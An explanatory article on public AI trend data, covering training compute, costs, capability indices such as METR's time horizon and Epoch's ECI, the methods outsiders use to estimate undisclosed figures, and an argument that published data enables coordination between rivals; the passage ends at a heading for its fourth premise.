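# Public data on AI trends as infrastructure for governance and coordination

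## What public AI trend data is and who publishes it

Trend data on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of repeated measurements or estimates, comparable over time, of the inputs, costs and capabilities of AI systems. A small number of nonprofits, universities and public bodies compile most of the public data, largely from outside the companies that build the systems. Some laws now impose duties based on quantities in this data, and chip export controls use related units.

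Today's leading AI systems are models, which are large mathematical functions. Developers train a model by adjusting its settings as they run it on enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Training consists of arithmetic that outsiders can in principle count, and computing power ("compute") is the quantity with the longest record. Models trained with more compute have mostly been more capable. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) points out that developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Data centres are visible in satellite images while still under construction. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps the largest public databases on the subject.

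Cost is worth tracking because it limits how many organisations can stay near the frontier of AI development. People care about compute and cost because of capability, which is much harder to measure than either.

### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models, those among the most capable or most compute-intensive at their release, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

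AI chips differ so much in speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), that a count of them is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) that would have the same total speed. According to its *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. These came to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the mix shifted to faster chips.

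Global AI compute passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch also estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. Running a trained model for users, called inference, also depends on memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch published a separate index that includes them. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute alone.

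### Cost

"The cost of AI" can mean at least three things, one of which is the cost of training a single model. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to train, and that spending on large training runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. These estimates include the cost of the chips in proportion to how much of their lifetime each run uses, rather than the full price of the machines.

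A company's total computing bill is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

By contrast, the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. When AI seems to be getting both more expensive and cheaper, the reader is usually looking at two different data series.

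### Capability

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that a computer or a person can mark. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and recently that has happened quickly. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem, and both come up often in public debate.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, hires professionals to do most of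 them, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success varies with the time the task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The figure for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about four minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little with which to set an upper limit. In May 2026, METR added a still stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its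 current tasks. METR had logged no further update by early October.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. It does not mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in 12 hours, because the human times are for people new to the project and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. The horizon also depends on the success rate. At 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains with some justification that the public mostly sees the 50% figure.

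Epoch takes a different route with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index that puts results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a collaboration between Epoch and researchers at Google DeepMind, and it borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

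expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch rates WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, at 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score therefore rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all three quantities at once from a table of models' benchmark scores.

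The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By mid-November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places. Epoch tried both on real tasks from its own office, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and it changed its statistical method in November 2026, so an old model's score can shift a little even if no one has retested the model.

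### What trend data is not

Public debate tends to conflate several kinds of numbers. The length of task that AI can handle is a good example for distinguishing them, because Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents several kinds side by side.

METR's chart is trend data because an outside body applied one procedure to many companies' models. At 80% success, the chart reaches tasks of about four hours with Mythos Preview. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast. It extended a curve of this kind past the last measurement, and its fast scenario had AI completing tasks of several months by about now. Even if a forecast starts from excellent data, its later points are assumptions. The same organisation can publish both trend data and forecasts, as Epoch did with its databases and its report *AI in 2030*.

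Company disclosures are a third kind of trend data. OpenAI and Google have each released figures on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's tasks. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam thinks these figures should replace the benchmark charts. Unlike benchmarks, they measure real, messy work in one firm, using that firm's own method. OpenAI's figures form a monthly series, but the company decides whether to continue it.

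A safety evaluation tests whether a particular model could do a particular kind of harm. METR also performs these, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes one for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release. The evaluator may see confidential material that the public never sees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers METR's assessment of a whole company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the firm was improving its models at close to twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and according to METR it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust, whereas they can download the raw data and analysis code for the time-horizon series.

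Market analysts sell reports on many of the same topics as the public databases, especially chip shipments, but subscribers generally may not republish the contents. Public and paid data are not entirely separate, since Epoch AI bases its chip ownership figures partly on outside analysts' estimates.

### The main publishers

Epoch AI covers the widest range, with data on training compute, chips, data centres, company finances and benchmark scores. METR's main series is the time horizon. METR does not promise a complete record, and several prominent models, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon when it last updated its list.

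Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report that compiles figures on research output, investment, model performance, regulation and public opinion from many sources. It commissions some of its material from Epoch, so a figure that appears in both may well come from a single estimate.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, some before release. It publishes results on how fast security-relevant abilities, such as hacking, are improving.

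The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, collects internationally comparable figures on AI investment and the share of firms that use AI, and maintains a catalogue of national AI policies. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. Its results are official statistics, meaning that a public body produces them under a legal mandate and published professional rules. Neither the OECD nor the Census Bureau measures how capable AI models are.

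### What a user can download

Anyone can download Epoch's databases for free, mostly as CSV files (plain tables that any spreadsheet program can open).

| Epoch database | Contents |
|---|---|
| AI Models | Over 3,500 models since 1950: training compute, size, training data, cost, hardware |
| AI Chip Sales | Shipments and total computing power, by chip designer |
| AI Chip Owners | Large companies' shares of the world's AI chips |
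| AI Chip Users | Compute that five leading developers use, whoever owns it |
| AI Data Centers | Location, power capacity and construction dates |
| Benchmarks | Model scores on more than 40 tests |
| AI Companies | Revenue, funding, staff and compute |
| Machine Learning Hardware | Specifications and prices of over 170 processors |

Epoch keeps its data on who owns AI compute and who uses it in separate files because the owners and users are often different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, while most frontier developers rent the chips they train on.

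Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) is updated daily and published under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may copy, redistribute and build on the data if they credit Epoch. It includes a suggested citation and a short piece of code that loads the table. It also divides the models into subsets with different thresholds, which matters when comparing figures. "Frontier" models were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, a threshold that rises every year, while "large-scale" models took more than a fixed 10²³ FLOP to train. Each record also has an uncertainty label. At the loosest level, "Speculative", the true figure may be up to 30 times larger or smaller.

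### What companies keep back

Such labels are necessary because developers rarely publish a model's training compute, the number of chips they used or the cost of the run. They used to disclose more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's training compute as 3.14×10²³ FLOP. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Withholding these details has since become normal for closed models, which customers can use but not download. Most exceptions are developers who release their models openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, stated in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million.

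Chipmakers are not much more open, and Epoch has to piece together sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

Grok 4 was on METR's chart by July 2025, and in September 2026 it was still the largest training run Epoch knew of, even though the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Perhaps no developer has used more compute on a single model since then, or perhaps one has but has not released enough information for outsiders to estimate it.

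## How outsiders estimate what companies do not publish

Because developers disclose so little, most training compute figures in public databases are outsiders' estimates from partial evidence. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, based on the training time, the hardware xAI had available, and public statements by the company and Musk.

The methods an outsider can use depend on what the developer has disclosed. Two of them are simple multiplications. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example for both because Meta disclosed enough for anyone to do the calculations.

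### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its models database, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a wider range of 20–60% for language models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, but say they are unsure.

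Meta's fact sheet for Llama 3.1 405B lists a training time of 30.84 million H100-hours. On the 16,384 H100s that Erben and colleagues report, that is about 78 days of continuous running. An H100 peaks at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, so those hours at full speed would give about 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP. At 30–50% utilisation, the estimated training compute is 3.3–5.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

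Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with roughly doubles its speed, so an outsider who guesses the wrong number format can be off by a factor of two, even before accounting for utilisation. MedBERT, for example, is a small model for medical records. Its developers said that they trained it for one week on one chip, but did not give the number format or say whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI reckons that these missing details alone could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of four.

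Outsiders can estimate the chip-hours used to train a model from its training cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large, a French model, by combining its known training cost with a cloud company's rental price for chips. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, about as precise an estimate as such a vague figure allows.

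### Counting operations

The parameter method ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that training requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces, often words or parts of words, that developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Only active parameters count because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token.

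Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 405×10⁹ × 15.6×10¹², or about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

This matches the hardware figure if the chips ran at about 35% utilisation. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because 35% is the value that makes the two calculations agree. But 35% is ordinary for a run of this kind. If the calculations had agreed only at 5% or 90%, at least one of Meta's figures would have been wrong or incomplete.

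The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a text, which grows with the length of the passages. This matters little for Llama, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of the training on passages of up to 131,000. Erben and colleagues made a detailed count that includes this computation and got 4.06×10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more than the simple formula gives.

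For older or unusual models, researchers estimate training compute by working through the design layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. It gets about 7×10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a five-millionth of Llama's total. A similar count gives about 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million the paper reports.

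The hardware and parameter methods generally agree to within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. This agreement is only partly reassuring. The comparison uses Epoch's own database, and Epoch co-founder Jaime Sevilla is an author of both the study and the earlier guide to the methods. More importantly, researchers can only compare the methods on models whose developers disclosed the details needed for both, and those are mostly the models about which there was least doubt.

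Epoch AI expresses the remaining doubt with uncertainty labels, each meant as a 90% interval. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth and a "Likely" one within a factor of 10. Epoch cites GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" figure, because its estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label allows anything from about 7×10²³ to 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP. The evidence on GPT-4 probably supports a narrower range, but the label is too coarse to show this.

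### Working backwards from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the hardware nor the size of a model, Epoch may infer its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The estimates differ somewhat across benchmarks, and Epoch takes the median. Its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6×10²⁵ FLOP) and GPT-4o (3.8×10²⁵ FLOP) came from this method.

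Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 2.6×10²⁵ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10²⁴ | 1.5×10²⁵ |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10²⁴ | 3.4×10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²⁴ |

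The compute estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is off by less than a factor of two, but the error puts the model on the wrong side of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-V2 did much better on tests than its compute would suggest, so the method overestimated its compute.

The curves also go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overstate the compute of newer ones. For this reason, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family and declined to give a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. It also gave no figure for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly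 on the compute used for that work, so the usual relationship between score and training compute may not hold. Epoch listed them as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP because of their quality and OpenAI's resources.

Test scores influence which models Epoch examines as well as what it concludes about them. To list models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch reviewed releases from companies known to have enough hardware, then searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as ones already known to exceed that threshold. By mid-2025 it had found 33, plus 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. This method could easily miss a large training run by a lesser-known company if the resulting model was mediocre.

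The more serious problem is that these estimates can lead to circular arguments. Regulators care about training compute largely because it is a sign of capability that a developer can measure before release. But if an outsider infers compute from test scores, someone else may then cite that estimate as evidence that the model is capable. The estimate adds no information about capability beyond the scores and introduces a twofold error, so the scores are better evidence.

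Some compute estimates are inferred from benchmark scores by assuming a relationship between the two. If a chart of scores against compute includes these estimates, it will show a relationship partly because one was assumed in the estimates. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of such analyses, and its database records the method behind each estimate so that users can filter them. This helps people who download the data, but not those who see a single figure in an article. An inferred figure close to a legal threshold is still a good reason to ask the developer for its records.

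### Chip sales from company accounts

To estimate how much computing power exists in total, researchers start from chipmakers' accounts, since listed companies have to report revenue even if they don't disclose how many chips they sold. For Nvidia, Epoch splits quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip types using what executives told investors, then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate the number sold.

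Google's TPUs take more steps. Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and arranges manufacture. Epoch AI explains its calculation for 2024 as follows:

1. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion. Its executives said that custom AI processors made up about 65–70% of this, with networking chips making up the rest, which gives $8–8.5 billion.
2. Meta, the other main customer for these processors, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. That leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google.
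3. Epoch estimates what each kind of TPU costs to make, including the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60% of the sale price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.
4. Dividing spending by price gives the number of chips, once Epoch has estimated which generations of TPU were in production in each quarter.

Epoch runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and a 90% interval. The weakest input is the mix of chip generations, which relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. Prices are also disputed. Epoch's median estimate for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000.

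*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. This can be roughly checked against Broadcom's sales. Its AI chip sales for May to July were $16.7 billion, according to Reuters (*Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028*, 2026). Custom processors made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (*半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*, 2026). At an estimated $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, leaving $2.6 billion in sales to Broadcom's other custom processor customers. That is plausible, but Broadcom's financial quarter does not match the calendar quarter, and the price estimate predates the newest TPUs.

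The split between Broadcom's customers has also become harder to estimate. In 2024, subtracting Meta's spending was enough to isolate Google's. By mid-2026 Broadcom had six customers for custom processors, and Anthropic, which buys TPUs itself, had overtaken Google as the largest.

### Data centres from satellite images and permits

Chip sales figures give little information about where the chips went, so Epoch searches news reports and satellite images for large data centres, then studies the images along with permits and company statements. The cooling units are the most useful feature of the images. AI data centres produce so much heat that much of the cooling equipment sits outdoors, on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Researchers count the units, measure their fans, and use this to estimate how much power the site could use without overheating.

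According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times what its computing equipment uses. How much computing capacity that power supports depends on the chips. A standard server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a site with 237 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 186,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which covers a Nebraska site of that size, gives 199,000 H100-equivalents, based on four kinds of TPU.

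Some sites need other evidence. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, rented buildings and Meta's older data centres. According to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch estimated its capacity from land-use maps, permits for natural gas turbines, and images of the cooling equipment.

A cooling unit's capacity depends on how fast its fans turn, which a still image does not show. Epoch's researchers told TechSpot that fan speed can change a power estimate by as much as a factor of two. Epoch's overall 80% interval for a data centre's capacity is a factor of 1.5 either way. Outsiders would also find the work hard to repeat. Epoch publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch does not explain in detail how to analyse the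 images. Images also do not show who is using the chips or what for. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

### When companies disclosed the real figure

Companies have occasionally released a number that outsiders had been trying to estimate.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200), to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million |
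| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | about 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

The Nvidia figures exclude sales to China, for which estimates are less certain. The Hopper estimate is only about 8% too high, but it was not an independent prediction. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch fixed an error in its code in January 2026, found that the corrected model gave a higher Hopper total than Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions slightly to compensate. The Blackwell estimate, about 15% too low, is probably the fairer test of the method.

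Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres, was much worse. Epoch had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two sites built for Anthropic held about a million of the chips. To estimate the total, it had to guess how much of Anthropic's supply was at those sites and how much of Amazon's output went to Anthropic, and errors in the two guesses multiply. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch replaced its estimate in March, though it could not tell whether "landed" meant delivered or already in use.

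In January 2026 Epoch also raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs, measured in H100 equivalents, by 36% without any new information from Google or Broadcom. Experts had persuaded it that Google had moved to newer TPU generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%. Epoch publishes dated explanations of these changes, so users can find out which version of a number they have.

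### What outsiders cannot estimate for today's closed models

For closed models released in 2026, outsiders usually do not know the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens or the chip-hours, so neither multiplication will work. The benchmark method does not work either, because these models reason at length before answering. It also requires models of similar ability whose compute is already known, and few recent models qualify.

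Data-centre estimates give a rough upper limit on the training a company could have done at one site. Omaha's 199,000 H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, would perform about 6×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's figure for Grok 4. The compute a developer actually used may be higher or lower, because it may spread training over several sites or use most of a site to serve customers.

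Newer training methods have made a model's training compute harder to estimate. Most of the compute used to go into a single pass through a huge body of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes successful attempts more likely. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more. The total depends on how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer trained on. Developers seldom publish any of this. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies making reasoning models at the time, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods.

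A total in chip-hours would count all of this work without anyone needing to know the technique, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. The drawback is that when a company's chips are training one model while generating data for another, the logs do not reliably separate the chip-hours used for each.

A model's total training compute depends partly on whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out, because a developer can reuse the data for any number of models, much like text written by people. They would include work that is useful only to the model in training, and by that reasoning the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should probably count. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation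 among the activities that should be included. Two accountants with full access to a company's records could therefore report different totals for the same model if they followed different rules.

Combining models also makes training compute hard to count. If ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each are merged into a single mixture of experts, the total could be counted as 10²⁶ FLOP or as 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

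## The argument that published data makes coordination possible

Outsiders' estimates are rough and take a lot of work to produce. The main argument for publishing them anyway is that rival companies and governments can agree on limits more easily if they all accept the same figures. People who make this argument often describe the data as infrastructure or a public good. Both terms have exact meanings, and not all AI data fits them.

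### Infrastructure and public goods

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can easily stop others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the standard example of national defence, which protects everyone in a country whether or not they pay for it.

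Economists have no agreed definition of infrastructure. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Internet Infrastructure*, defines it as a resource that many people can use without using it up, that they want mainly for producing something else, and that is used to produce a wide range of goods and services. An uncrowded road fits this definition. A toll road also fits, although it isn't a public good, since its operator can turn drivers away.

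| Example | Public good? | Infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|
| Free database | Yes, once it is out | Yes |
| Subscription-only chip report | No | Partly |
| Confidential filing to a regulator | No | Hardly |

Anyone can download Epoch AI's free data without leaving less for others, and the licence lets anyone share copies, so Epoch could not take back what it has already published. People use the data mostly to make other things. In Epoch's 2025 user survey, these included a report on Germany's computing capacity, a forecast of AI progress and a set of flashcards.

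Epoch could, however, start charging for next year's update. Radio was similarly open to anyone with a set until digital technology let broadcasters lock out people who had not paid. The possibility of a charge is a weakness for anyone who wants to base a long-term agreement on the data, because the agreement would depend on the series continuing.

A subscription-only chip report is a club good because many people can use it at once but the seller can exclude those who don't pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues also class academic journals as club goods in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Because of the limits on republishing, subscribers can build less from such a report than from a free database, and a minister who relied on it in a dispute could not show the figures to the other side.

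Reading a confidential filing does not use it up, but the law bars nearly everyone except officials from reading it, and it has few uses beyond the regulator's own decisions. Those decisions can still be a public good. If a filing leads a regulator to block a dangerous model, that also protects people who have never heard of the filing.

### Why few users pay for public data

People who can use something without paying have little reason to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people and a radio station, but the example also works for two firms and a dataset. Suppose the dataset costs $150,000 to produce and is worth $100,000 to each firm. It is worth producing because its combined value to them is $200,000. The table gives each firm's gain or loss in thousands of dollars, with firm A's first.

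| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **A does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If both pay, they split the cost and each gains $25,000. But if B pays, A gains $100,000 by not paying, and if B does not pay, A loses $50,000 by paying alone. A therefore does better not to pay, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so neither pays and nobody produces the dataset.

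The problem goes away if one user values the data enough to cover the whole cost. A firm that valued the dataset at $160,000 would buy it alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states in this position.

Epoch's largest donor is in a somewhat similar position. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists gifts of more than $100,000. Those from June 2022 to January 2025 total about $14.5 million, of which $13.2 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its head of AI governance told Epoch that the foundation often uses figures from Epoch's reports in its work on when advanced AI will arrive, which guides its grants.

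Epoch also sells research, and sometimes gives the client a private report while publishing the data it collected for it. In 2025 it had 13 commissioned projects and consultations, and its clients included Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. This income subsidises the public data, but it also makes Epoch more likely to study questions that clients will pay for. In January 2026, Epoch said it would need larger donations to extend its satellite tracking of data centres to China.

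Epoch AI raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, so it was not short of money. But $5 million is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a little over an hour in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody can say exactly how much public data would be enough, because users have an incentive to understate what the data is worth to them.

### The argument in six premises

1. Rules that bind rivals need a quantity that all of them can refer to.
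2. The organisations that hold the figures withhold them or publish them selectively.
3. Outsiders can estimate the figures well enough.
4. Parties with opposed interests will accept the estimates.
5. The figures must be public, not only known to governments.
6. The gain from publication exceeds any harm.

The conclusion is that publication enables coordination, not that it is sufficient or necessary. Parties can agree on every figure and still not want a deal, or not trust each other to keep one. Other measures, such as inspections, might work better.

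The argument is less fragile than the words "need" and "must" suggest. Publication could enable some agreements even if a shared quantity were only helpful and confidential figures sometimes worked. The claim about gains and harms is separate because it concerns whether anyone should publish the data. Publication could make coordination possible and still be a bad idea. No author discussed below defends all six premises.

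### Premise 1: rivals need a shared quantity

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments should measure AI as systematically as they already measure inflation, road traffic and infection rates. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge. Their examples are good evidence that figures help a government manage its own affairs, but weaker evidence that rivals need them to make binding agreements with one another.

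Many binding rules contain no quantity. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons without setting numerical limits. A shared quantity matters most when a rule restricts scale or speed, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

The history of agreements between rivals could show how far the premise extends. If bans without numerical limits have held as well as agreements with them, the premise is true only of rules about scale. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging example of such a ban, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. But published statistics would probably not have exposed that programme, though inspections might have.

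### Premise 2: companies withhold or select

Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch's director, argues in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that most information about AI will by default stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and others get a limited and delayed view. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list reasons a developer might keep quiet, including trade secrets, reputation, legal liability and the worry that competitors will not disclose as much. They also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could lead some developers to test less rigorously.

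Selective publication is a separate problem. *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) describes how AI researchers use their own measures as informal self-regulation. A company that can choose which results to report has a reason to report the flattering ones.

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to learn a great deal from published papers, including how much compute it took to train a model. They did not want governments to seek inside information that an ordinary customer could not get. Less than two years later, OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4. A government that followed Whittlestone and Clark's plan today would learn much less than they expected.

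Governments could change this by ordering companies to publish their figures. Outsiders' estimates would then mainly serve as a check, and the need for it would depend on how honest the companies' figures were. An auditor with access to company records could find out by comparing them with the published figures.

### Premise 3: outsiders' estimates are good enough

What counts as good enough depends on the use. Because the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, an error in an estimate can be converted into time:

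error in years = ln(error factor) / ln 5

A factor-of-two error in an estimate is therefore equivalent to about five months of growth, and a factor-of-30 error, the limit of Epoch's loosest uncertainty label, to about two years. Errors of this size matter little on a chart that covers decades, but they matter a great deal if a rule depends on whether a particular model has exceeded a threshold.

The estimates are also weakest for new closed models, which rivals are most likely to want to limit. The best test of the estimates would be for developers to disclose the true figures for a random sample of models after a delay, so that the comparison is not limited to companies that volunteer.

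### Premise 4: opponents will accept the estimates

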